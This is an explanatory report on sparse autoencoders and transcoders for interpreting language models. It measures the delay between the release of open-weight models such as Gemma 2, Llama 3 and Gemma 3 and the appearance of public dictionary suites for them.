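# How long after an open-weight model's release do public sparse autoencoder and transcoder suites appear?

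## What are sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and how is their delay measured?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, whatever the licence. Well-known examples include Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 families, both from 2024. Anyone with the weights can compute every number inside the model as it processes a text, but the numbers come without labels. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small neural networks that researchers train on these numbers to rewrite them as a short list of candidate concepts. They are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs, step by step.

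Each sparse autoencoder or transcoder fits one place in one model, so a new model normally needs a new set. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a comprehensive set for Gemma 2, says that the cost of such sets has limited research outside industry. Researchers without a large computing budget therefore often have to wait until somebody publishes one. A suite is a set of downloadable tools that covers every layer of at least one model. The release-to-suite lag is the time from the public release of a model's weights to the public release of a suite for that model.

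### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report of Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, lists 42 layers and 3,584 numbers per token for the 9-billion-parameter version, and 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token for the 2-billion-parameter version. An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one point inside the model.

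Every layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information from one token's position to another's. The MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. The units in the middle are the neurons. If x is a token's vector at the start of a layer, the layer computes

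u = x + Attention(x, earlier tokens)

x′ = u + MLP(u)

and hands x′ to the next layer. Both sublayers only add to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore describe the running vector as a residual stream, a channel that every layer reads from and writes to. At any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier sublayers have written. It is a narrow channel for the traffic it carries. A single MLP sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

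Developers often publish a model in two versions, base and instruction-tuned. The base model is trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, and the base version of Gemma 2 9B was trained on 8 trillion tokens. To make the instruction-tuned version, the Gemma Team trained the base model further on pairs of prompts and responses, then applied reinforcement learning using a second model that scores answers by human preference, and then averaged the models from these phases. The two versions have the same architecture but different weights, so their activations also differ.

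### Superposition

Some neurons in a language model respond to a single recognisable concept, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is some property of the input, such as "is written in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were always present,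 the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a readout along one picks up about 0.31 of its neighbour's value. The two directions further round contribute −0.81 each, which the ReLU removes. Sparse features seldom occur together, so the remaining error is rare. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a space of thousands of dimensions has far more room than the plane. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,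 Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare linear and ReLU readouts of two features stored in a single dimension. Every linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, while a ReLU readout recovers almost all of it as the features become rarer.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if perpendicular feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes, each neuron will respond to several features even though no two features overlap. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which training favours a polysemantic neuron without superposition. In it, a single neuron is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token. The average prediction error is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for only one feature, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two.

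Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that an activation is approximately a sum of a few feature directions from a large set. This seems to hold for many features but may not hold for all. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line, though sparse methods can still recover local structure in them.

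### Sparse autoencoders

On that assumption one can try to learn the stock of directions from a great many examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with two matrices. The encoder E turns an activation x into a much longer vector f, and the decoder D turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Here b and c are constant vectors, and σ is an activation rule that sets most entries of f to zero. Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations, and the corresponding entry of f is how much of that direction to add. Lieberum and colleagues call these learned directions latents to distinguish them from the features that the model itself may use. A latent may or may not match one of those features, but much of the earlier literature calls both "features". A dictionary is one trained SAE, fitted to one place in one model.

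To train a dictionary, researchers freeze the language model, run text through it, collect the activations, and adjust E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the number or size of the nonzero entries in f. The coefficient λ sets how much error the trainer will accept in exchange for fewer nonzero entries. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without any pressure towards sparsity, an SAE could reconstruct its inputs well without disentangling anything. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

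Early SAEs used a ReLU for σ and the sum of the entries of f, the L1 norm, as the penalty. The L1 norm penalises large values as well as numerous ones, so training shrinks the values of latents that should be active. Two newer rules decide whether a latent is active separately from estimating how strongly it is active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK, which keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no sparsity penalty because it fixes L0 directly, but it uses the same number of latents on every token, however much information the activation holds. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant that lets the number vary from token to token.

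The other rule is JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*. Each latent has a threshold θ of its own:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

The penalty is λ times the actual number of active latents. The thresholds θ are hard to train because a tiny change to one usually switches no latent on or off. The count for a single activation then stays the same, and the gradient provides no information about how to adjust the threshold. The loss averaged over many activations does change smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the scores that fall close to the threshold.

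In a two-dimensional example, the activation is x = (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder is the decoder transposed, with no constant terms, so each latent's score is the dot product of its direction with x. The scores are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. With a JumpReLU threshold of 4.5, only the third latent fires. It keeps its value of 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which rebuilds x exactly with L0 = 1. The first two directions could also rebuild x, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but that takes L0 = 2 and raises the sparsity penalty from λ to 2λ.

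With a plain ReLU instead of the threshold, all three latents fire, and their sum is (6, 8), twice the true activation. Subtracting 4.5 from every score would turn off the first two, but the third would then fire at 0.5 and rebuild only (0.3, 0.4). JumpReLU avoids this shrinkage problem by leaving scores above the threshold unchanged.

The example also fails for the activation (6, 8), where all three scores exceed 4.5 and the reconstruction is again twice as long as it should be. An encoder that copies the decoder can't handle the whole range of activations, so Lieberum and colleagues start training with the encoder equal to the transposed decoder and then let the two diverge. A perfect reconstruction with one latent also doesn't show that (0.6, 0.8) represents a concept. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation with a single latent,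 by having a direction for each, and would reveal no structure.

A dictionary trained on a base model can serve as a starting point for one on the instruction-tuned version. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) took SAEs from Gemma 3 base models and trained them further on chat responses, because most latents had carried over in earlier DeepMind experiments. Still, a dictionary for one version is only indirect evidence about the other.

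### Transcoders

An SAE describes what is present at one point in a model. It leaves open how the MLP sublayer got from its input to its output. A transcoder has nearly the same form as an SAE and a different target: it reads the vector that enters the MLP and predicts the vector that leaves it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, who gave the idea its first thorough test, trained theirs on

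loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and ‖f‖₁ is the L1 penalty from above. This is the harder task, because the transcoder never receives its target as input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods on a network whose MLP outputs are, by construction, sparse combinations of a fixed list of vectors, so that an SAE could in principle hit on the right dictionary. The transcoder did better on every metric, under each sparsity rule and level in the comparison. Imitating a computation apparently constrains the latents in a way that copying its result does not, at least in a network built to be sparse.

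Some of what an MLP does is close to linear, and using latents for that part is wasteful. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) introduced the skip transcoder in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. It reads and predicts the same vectors as an ordinary transcoder but adds a linear path W x to the output, so the latents only have to account for what the linear path misses.

A cross-layer transcoder goes further. Its latents read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the version of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, the prediction for layer 3 is

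ŷ₃ = D₁₃ f₁ + D₂₃ f₂ + D₃₃ f₃

where D₁₃ is the decoder from latents at layer 1 to the MLP output at layer 3. A concept that several layers reinforce in turn can thus appear once in the description rather than once per layer. The number of decoders grows quickly, however: a model with 26 layers needs 26 of them for ordinary transcoders and 351 for a cross-layer one.

The attraction of all these designs is that they make it possible to follow a computation from latent to latent. Suppose a researcher has SAEs on both sides of an MLP and finds, on one sentence, that a latent for Polish surnames helps to activate some later latent. The strength of that link depends on the state of thousands of neurons in between, and on another sentence it may be quite different. Dunefsky and colleagues show that with transcoders the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one on the same token is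 a product:

activation of the earlier latent × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder direction)

Only the first factor depends on the text, because the second is a dot product of fixed vectors, which anyone can compute from the weights. If the earlier latent writes along (0.6, 0.8) and the later one reads along (1, 0), the dot product is 0.6 on every input, and an activation of 5 adds 3 to the later latent's score. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar calculation to find which tokens most directly excite a certain latent in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which let them identify a latent for mainly Polish surnames without looking at any example text.

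When a path runs through attention, this kind of tracing shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it, because researchers hold the attention pattern fixed at its value for the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues list this among their method's shortcomings. Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent how a model produces its output. A LessWrong post, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, reports a toy model with a known multi-step mechanism, which the cross-layer transcoder rewrote as a sum of one-step mechanisms. The transcoder still predicted the right behaviour, and common sparsity penalties favoured the inaccurate mechanism. Per-layer transcoders remain a workable alternative. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses a public set of them for the Qwen-3 models.

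### Starting and stopping the clock

The delay runs from the day a model's weights become downloadable to the day the dictionaries' weights do. Announcing the model, or letting people query it only through an online service, does not count as releasing it.

Papers are an unreliable guide to that second date. When Paulo and colleagues published their comparison, they had put the skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B online and promised the rest, including those for Gemma 2 2B, "soon". The title page of *Gemma Scope 2* is dated 16 September 2025, but that date applies to the document, not the files.

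What was released also matters, because a release can stop at any of three stages. The first is a demo or an API that lets people view latents, or sometimes manipulate them, on someone else's server. Gao and colleagues released code and dictionaries for GPT-2 small, but only a viewer for their GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million latents. With only a viewer, outsiders can browse a dictionary but cannot run it on their own data.

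The second stopping point is a downloadable dictionary for a single layer. A researcher can use it to detect or alter latents at that layer, on any text, but cannot follow a computation up through the model. According to Lieberum and colleagues, most SAE work on modern models had stopped at this point, and they consider a comprehensive set essential for tracing circuits. The third stopping point is a full suite, which must cover every layer and not just a selected few. *Gemma Scope* covers all layers of the 2B and 9B base models but only three layers of the 27B one, so it is a full suite only for the two smaller models. Each lag should therefore be reported for a particular model rather than a family, along with whether the suite was trained on the base or the instruction-tuned version.

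Many models have no suite, and leaving them out would distort the measured delay. Suppose two of four models received suites after 2 and 6 months, and the other two still have none after 12 and 18 months. The average delay for the first two is 4 months, but the average for all four must be at least (2 + 6 + 12 + 18) / 4 = 9.5 months. That minimum rises with every month that either remaining model goes without a suite. Statisticians call such unfinished cases right-censored, meaning the delay is known only to exceed a certain length.

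Leaving out models that don't yet have a suite would most distort comparisons over time. A model released three months ago can have a measured lag of at most three months, so the only recent models counted would be those whose suites appeared quickly. The average lag would therefore be shorter for recent models even if suites weren't appearing any faster.

The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each model without a suite for as long as it has been observed. In the example, one of four models gets its suite at 2 months, leaving three quarters without one. One of the remaining three gets its suite at 6 months, leaving 3/4 × 2/3, or one half, so the median wait is 6 months. The median is also safer to quote than the average, because some models may never receive a suite, which would leave the average wait undefined.

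## How long after Gemma 2 and Llama 3 did public suites appear?

Google released Gemma 2 9B and 27B on 27 June 2024, and Google DeepMind published the Gemma Scope suite 34 days later, on 31 July. Gemma 2 2B came out the same day as Gemma Scope. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B on 23 July, and a team centred on Fudan University published a full suite for it by 27 October, at most 96 days later.

No other model in the two families is known for certain to have had a full suite by the end of 2024. Llama 3 8B may have had one within 82 days of its release. For the larger models, public releases covered a few layers at most.

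### Gemma 2: a suite from the model's own developer

Google's *Gemma releases* (2024) dates the 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models to 27 June. Developers could download the weights immediately from Kaggle and Hugging Face, according to Google's *Gemma 2 is now available to researchers and developers*. The same post listed a 2.6-billion-parameter model as "upcoming". Google released that model's weights as Gemma 2 2B on 31 July, when *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) presented the model together with Gemma Scope.

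Counting from the June announcement would give the 2B model a lag of 34 days too, but nobody outside Google could download it in those weeks, so nobody outside was waiting for tools. The lag is zero, even though the dictionaries took time to train, because DeepMind had the weights before the public did and could work on them in private. An outside group can only begin on release day.

The end date is equally certain. Lieberum and colleagues announced on 31 July that the dictionaries were freely available, and Hugging Face's *Google releases Gemma 2 2B, ShieldGemma and Gemma Scope* describes the 2B model and the suite as parts of one release. Lieberum and colleagues also published a workshop version of their paper that November. Using that date would lengthen the gap for the 9B model from 34 days to more than four months, although researchers had been using the files since July.

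Gemma Scope has a regular core with some extras around it. In each layer Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites: the output of the attention heads (before the last matrix of the attention sublayer), the output of the MLP sublayer, and the residual stream at the end of the layer. At every site they trained two widths, meaning two sizes of dictionary. The 2B model has dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents, and the 9B model has dictionaries of 16,384 and 131,072. With 26 layers in one model and 42 in the other, the core comes to

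(26 × 3 × 2) + (42 × 3 × 2) = 156 + 252 = 408 dictionaries

which accounts for the "more than 400" in DeepMind's announcement. The paper's other figure, over 2,000, counts every sparsity setting separately. Most combinations of model, layer, site and width come in several versions with a different L0, so that a user can choose between a shorter list of latents and a more accurate reconstruction.

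The 408 core dictionaries contain about 25 million latents. Six very wide ones, with about a million latents each, bring the total above 30 million, though Lieberum and colleagues expect many of the latents to overlap. At one layer in the middle of each model, they also trained dictionaries of seven widths, doubling from 16,384 latents to about a million. Researchers can use these to study feature splitting, in which one broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

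The narrowest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion, and nearly all the rest on 8 billion. The text came from the same distribution as the first Gemma models' pretraining data, which Google has not published. The dictionaries have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, so anyone may reuse them with credit, even commercially. The Gemma 2 models have a separate Google licence.

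Coverage outside the core is much thinner. Gemma Scope covers only three of the 27B model's 46 layers (10, 22 and 34, counting from zero), in the residual stream only and at a single width. The instruction-tuned 9B model also has SAEs at three layers, again only in the residual stream. The only set of transcoders is for the 2B base model. In August 2024, a researcher tracing computations through the MLPs of Gemma 2 9B therefore had SAEs on either side of each MLP but no transcoder to approximate the MLP itself.

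### Llama 3.1 8B: a suite from outsiders

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B on 23 July 2024. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a suite for it, built by researchers who had no part in making the model. The first version of the paper is dated 27 October, 96 days after the model's release, and links to the files as already public. The files may have gone up some days earlier, so 96 days is an upper limit.

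He and colleagues covered four sites in each of the 32 layers: the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output, and a transcoder for the MLP. They trained each at two widths, 8 and 32 times the 4,096 numbers in the model's residual stream, or 32,768 and 131,072 latents. That makes

32 × 4 × 2 = 256 dictionaries

with about 21 million latents in all. Of the 256, 64 are transcoders, two for every layer. There is only one dictionary for each combination of layer, site and width, so Llama Scope gives its users no choice of sparsity, unlike Gemma Scope. In latents the two suites are closer in size than a comparison of 256 with "over 2,000" would suggest.

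The team trained on text from SlimPajama, a public dataset, with each document cut to 1,024 tokens. Other groups can therefore get the same text and repeat or extend the work, which they cannot do with Gemma Scope.

He and colleagues first trained the dictionaries as TopK SAEs, with three changes to the recipe. First, they ranked latents by activation multiplied by the length of the latent's decoder column, because a latent with a modest activation and a long column can add more to the reconstruction than one with a large activation and a short column. Second, they let many latents fire at the start and reduced the number to K over the first tenth of training, because with K fixed from the start, some latents did not activate until halfway through. Third, after training they replaced the TopK rule with a threshold set so that K latents fire on average, which makes the finished dictionaries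 behave like JumpReLU SAEs.

In their comparison of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, He and colleagues list Gemma Scope transcoders for "Gemma-2 2B & 9B", but DeepMind made them only for the 2B. Llama 3.1 8B was therefore the larger of the two models with a public transcoder for every layer, and researchers who wanted such a set for a model of 8 or 9 billion parameters had to wait until October 2024. For SAEs, however, Gemma Scope was still the most extensive open set shortly before Llama Scope came out, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a paper from the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

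### Earlier and unfinished dictionaries for the Llama models

Llama 3.1 updated the Llama 3 models, which Meta (2024) had released on 18 April with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions. EleutherAI released the first public dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, well before Gemma Scope or Llama Scope appeared.

The exact release date of EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x* (2024) is uncertain. Its change history lists three renamings of the files on 9 July, so they were online by then, 82 days after Llama 3's release. They probably weren't online before June, because EleutherAI built its training software around the TopK recipe that Gao and colleagues published that month. Each dictionary has 131,072 latents, 32 times the width of the residual stream, which explains the "32x" in the name. EleutherAI trained the dictionaries on the residual stream with text from RedPajama,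 a public dataset, and released them under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

It is harder to tell whether this was a full suite. EleutherAI describes the set as "organized by layer" but does not list the layers on its model card, the short description that accompanies the files. Its example for loading a dictionary uses layer 10, and the repository also has folders for layers 19 and 28. If all 32 layers are there, Llama 3 8B had the first full suite in either family, made by a group outside Meta at least three weeks before Gemma Scope. The description of Gemma Scope as the most extensive set doesn't rule this out, because a set with one dictionary per layer would still be much smaller than DeepMind's.

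A second, incomplete set followed almost at once. The first files of EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* (2024) date from 12 July, 85 days after the model's release. The repository holds dictionaries for the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and for 16 of the 32 layers: the odd-numbered layers from 1 to 29, and layer 24. Only the layer 24 dictionary, uploaded on 16 July, had finished training, on about 8.5 billion tokens. The others were early checkpoints, saved partway through training. EleutherAI promised on the repository's card to update them as training went on, but ten months later no dictionary had changed since the 16 July upload.

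An early checkpoint loads and runs like any other dictionary, so counting downloadable files would give all 17 equal weight. It would be fairer to date this release from 16 July, when it had one finished layer. That was 89 days after the model came out.

EleutherAI published less for Llama 3.1 8B. Its *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* contains two dictionaries, for the MLP outputs of layers 23 and 29. The wider *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* has four, covering the MLP output and the residual stream at the same two layers. The wider set was trained to reconstruct well at several values of K at once, so users can change the sparsity when they run it. The repositories give upload times only in rounded months, which suggest late summer or early autumn of 2024 for the wider set. The narrower set is older, since the wider set's card refers to it. Both were probably public before Llama Scope.

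Individuals also released SAEs. The *Llama3-8B-IT* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists an SAE by Julius Han for layer 25 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B under July 2024. Neuronpedia's month labels are approximate, so the delay after the model's release can't be given in days.

### Goodfire's demo, API and downloads

The company Goodfire put a working product online before releasing weights. *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (McGrath, 2024) introduced a chat interface to the instruction-tuned model on 25 September 2024, 160 days after Llama 3 8B came out. The interface used one SAE on the residual stream at layer 19. Visitors could see which latents had contributed to a reply, change their values, and read the new reply.

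The interface made these changes without losing what the SAE had failed to capture. Write the activation as x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε the error. The software changes one latent from f to f′, recomputes the reconstruction, and adds the old error back. Everything except the altered latent cancels, and the new activation is

x̃ = x + (f′ − f) d

where d is the latent's direction. If d is (0.6, 0.8) and a user raises the latent from 5 to 7, the activation moves by (1.2, 1.6). The remaining layers then run on the altered activation as usual.

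Some latents responded well to this treatment, while other similar-looking ones had little or no effect. McGrath suspects that certain concepts are spread over several layers. An SAE at layer 19 would then capture only part of such a concept, and later layers would compute the rest regardless of the change. If so, using an SAE at only one layer limits even turning a latent up and down, as well as tracing long computations.

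McGrath deliberately trained Goodfire's SAE on chat data, using activations from the instruction-tuned model as it processed LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. SAEs trained on web text or on a base model also produced interesting latents but transferred less well to chat. He conjectures that important latents fire on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which web text does not contain. This matters for the two big suites because DeepMind and the Fudan team both trained mainly on base models. It is not certain that either model family had a full suite in 2024 for its instruction-tuned versions, which are the ones most people talk to. SAEs covered three layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and one or two layers of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B.

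The wait was much shorter for Llama 3.3 70B. Meta released the model on 6 December 2024, and 17 days later, on 23 December, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, opened access to a version with SAE latents through an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to Goodfire's servers. They believed it was the most capable openly available model with interpretability tools.

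In one demonstration, they had the model describe the Andromeda Galaxy while they turned up a latent for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4, a few pirate phrases appeared. At 0.6, the whole style had changed and the galaxy's size was wrong, but most other facts were still right. At 1.0, many facts were wrong, and some of these were restated in nautical units such as knots.

Goodfire released weights on 10 January 2025, when its post *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* offered one SAE for each model as a download. That was 35 days after the release of Llama 3.3 70B and 171 days after that of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE for the 70B model is at layer 50 and has an L0 of 121. The SAE for the 8B model, which Goodfire trained on the instruction-tuned version, is at layer 19 and has an L0 of 91.

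Goodfire's hosted set of latents was also incomplete. McGrath and colleagues report removing about 30% of the latents from their Llama 3.1 8B SAE and 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B to keep out harmful content. These figures overstate how many usable latents were missing because they include dead latents, which never fire. Safety researchers could ask for the full set. Users of the hosted version would also lose access if Goodfire shut down its servers, whereas downloaded weights would keep working.

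### How the answer changes with the stopping point

The table gives each lag in days from the model's release. "None" means that the publisher did not include such tools in the releases described above.

| Model and release date | Publisher of the tools | Any access | Download for at least one layer | SAEs for every layer | Transcoders for every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 31 July 2024 | Google DeepMind (developer) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
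| Gemma 2 9B, 27 June 2024 | Google DeepMind (developer) | 34 | 34 | 34 | none |
| Gemma 2 27B, 27 June 2024 | Google DeepMind (developer) | 34 | 34 | none | none |
| Llama 3 8B, 18 April 2024 | EleutherAI (outsider) | at most 82 | at most 82 | at most 82 if the first set is complete, otherwise none | none |
| Llama 3 8B, 18 April 2024 | Goodfire (outsider) | 160 | none | none | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 23 July 2024 | EleutherAI (outsider) | probably under 96 | probably under 96 | none | none |
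| Llama 3.1 8B, 23 July 2024 | Fudan-led team (outsider) | at most 96 | at most 96 | at most 96 | at most 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 23 July 2024 | Goodfire (outsider) | at most 171 | 171 | none | none |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 6 December 2024 | Goodfire (outsider) | 17 | 35 | none | none |

The choice of stopping point matters most for the largest models. People could try out latents in Llama 3.3 70B after 17 days and run a dictionary on private data after 35, but neither release let them follow a computation from the first layer to the last. For Gemma 2 2B, the stopping point makes no difference.

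DeepMind released full suites for its own models faster than outsiders did, taking 0 and 34 days against at most 96 for outsiders, or 82 if EleutherAI's first set is complete. But there are only three or four suites to compare, and DeepMind's two came out together from a single project. Outsiders could be quick when they covered only a single layer. Goodfire took about as long to release one dictionary for a 70B model as DeepMind took to release several hundred for the 2B and 9B models, although DeepMind may have started before the models' release.

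A lag also depends on when a publisher takes an interest in a model. Goodfire released its dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on the same day, so the lag for the smaller, easier 8B model was 171 days, almost five times as long as for the 70B model. Goodfire only began offering downloads in January 2025, so the 171 days are a poor measure of how long an SAE for an 8B model takes to train.

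The three certain suites appeared an average of 43 days after their models' release, but this average leaves out models that still had no suite. A fuller count, up to 31 December 2024, covers nine models: Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B; Llama 3 8B and 70B; Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B; and Llama 3.3 70B. It excludes Llama 3.2, a set of smaller and image-reading models released in September. Six of the nine seem to have had no full suite by the end of December, though Llama 3 8B is a doubtful case.

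The Kaplan–Meier estimate starts with nine models. Gemma 2 2B gets its suite on day 0, which leaves 8/9 without one. Llama 3.3 70B was only 25 days old at the end of the year, so it leaves the count before anything else happens. Gemma 2 9B is then one of seven models still waiting on day 34, and Llama 3.1 8B one of six on day 96. The estimated share without a suite after 96 days is

8/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 ≈ 0.63

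If EleutherAI's first set does cover every layer of Llama 3 8B, there is one more success, on day 82 at the latest, and the share becomes

8/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 ≈ 0.51

Either way, the share of models still without a public suite stays above one half through the end of the year. The median wait in 2024 was therefore longer than any completed wait, and the year's data cover too short a period to estimate it.

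## Did the wait get shorter for models released since 2025?

The wait did not get consistently shorter. Google DeepMind's suite for Gemma 3 came out 282 days after the main models, compared with 34 days for Gemma 2 9B. Alibaba covered four of its Qwen3.5 models after about two months, but the same release covered three Qwen3 models that were already a year old. Outside researchers sometimes published within weeks, but usually for only a single model or a few layers. Transcoders remain the scarcest tool, and as of early December 2026, no model released after August 2025 is known to have a public set of them for every layer.

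### Gemma 3: a longer wait for a much larger suite

Google released Gemma 3 on 12 March 2025 (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025, *Introducing Gemma 3*) in sizes of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. It added a 270-million-parameter model on 14 August (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025, *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*). McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 for all five sizes on 19 December, 282 days after the first four models and 127 days after the smallest.

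The 270M model came out late in the project, 33 days before the date on the title page of the Gemma Scope 2 paper, so its 127-day wait doesn't mean that DeepMind worked faster on it. Slow publication could explain some of the 282-day wait for the first four models. But if DeepMind had put the files online on the title-page date, 16 September, that wait would still have been 188 days, more than five times as long as the wait for Gemma 2 9B.

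People who wanted to browse labelled latents on a web page waited even longer. On 28 January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the weights were final but Neuronpedia was still uploading pages and automatic labels for some of the models. They expected the uploads to finish by 14 February, 339 days after the release of Gemma 3.

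The longer wait bought far more coverage. The first Gemma Scope covered every layer of two base models. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of ten models: five sizes, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The five sizes have 18, 26, 34, 48 and 62 layers, which makes 188. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at the same three sites as before, at two widths (16,384 and 262,144 latents), so the SAEs in the regular part of the suite come to

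188 layers × 3 sites × 2 widths × 2 versions = 2,256 dictionaries

The same count gave 408 for Gemma Scope. The number of files is again larger because each of these SAEs comes at two sparsity levels, with L0 targets of 10 and 100. DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to train over a trillion parameters in total.

All ten models also have transcoders at every layer, with and without the linear skip path. Researchers can now trace a computation through the MLPs of a 27B chat model, whereas DeepMind's earlier tools allowed this only for a base model less than a tenth of that size.

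Each model has a wider choice of dictionaries at four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way up), with up to about a million latents in the residual stream. The same four layers share a crosscoder, an SAE trained on the activations of several layers at once. In DeepMind's version, each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and the later ones. In the 27B model, the four layers are 16, 31, 40 and 53, so a latent that reads from layer 31 can help reconstruct layers 31, 40 and 53 but not 16. A single latent can therefore represent a concept that persists across all four layers, which would take four latents in separate SAEs.

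Only the 270M and 1B models have cross-layer transcoders. One for the 27B model would need 1,953 decoders, compared with 171 for the 270M model and 351 for the 1B model. McDougall and colleagues report that the cross-layer versions gave simpler graphs than ordinary transcoders, with fewer latents accounting for a given share of the influence on the model's next token. Researchers outside DeepMind can't use these files to check whether that advantage holds in the larger models.

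DeepMind had also changed how it trained dictionaries. Ordinary SAEs suffer from feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept, such as prepositions, stops firing on cases that a narrower latent already covers. To reduce this, DeepMind used Matryoshka training, in which the first few latents must rebuild the activation alone, then a larger group that contains them must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The early latents therefore have to stay general. A second change replaced the usual sparsity penalty with one that grows with the squared distance from a chosen L0, which let the trainers target a particular sparsity. A third change penalised latents that fire too often, and McDougall and colleagues report that it could eliminate every latent active more than 10% of the time.

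DeepMind's first suite appeared 34 days after release for Gemma 2 and 282 days after release for Gemma 3, but the comparison is less one-sided when each model size is counted separately. One hundred days after release, two of the three Gemma 2 sizes had a full suite from DeepMind and no Gemma 3 size did. By day 282, all five Gemma 3 sizes had one, while Gemma 2 was still at two out of three. When Gemma Scope 2 appeared, 540 days after Gemma 2's release, it covered every layer of Gemma 3 27B, while DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 27B still covered only three layers.

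One Gemma 3 model also had SAEs from outside Google long before December. David Chanin and collaborators used leftover computing time at the end of a term at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, to train Matryoshka SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. Their post, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, describes the sets as covering all layers, but its tables for the two Gemma 2 models omit the last layer, so the Gemma 3 set may omit it too. The loss would be small, since no later layer uses the last layer's output.

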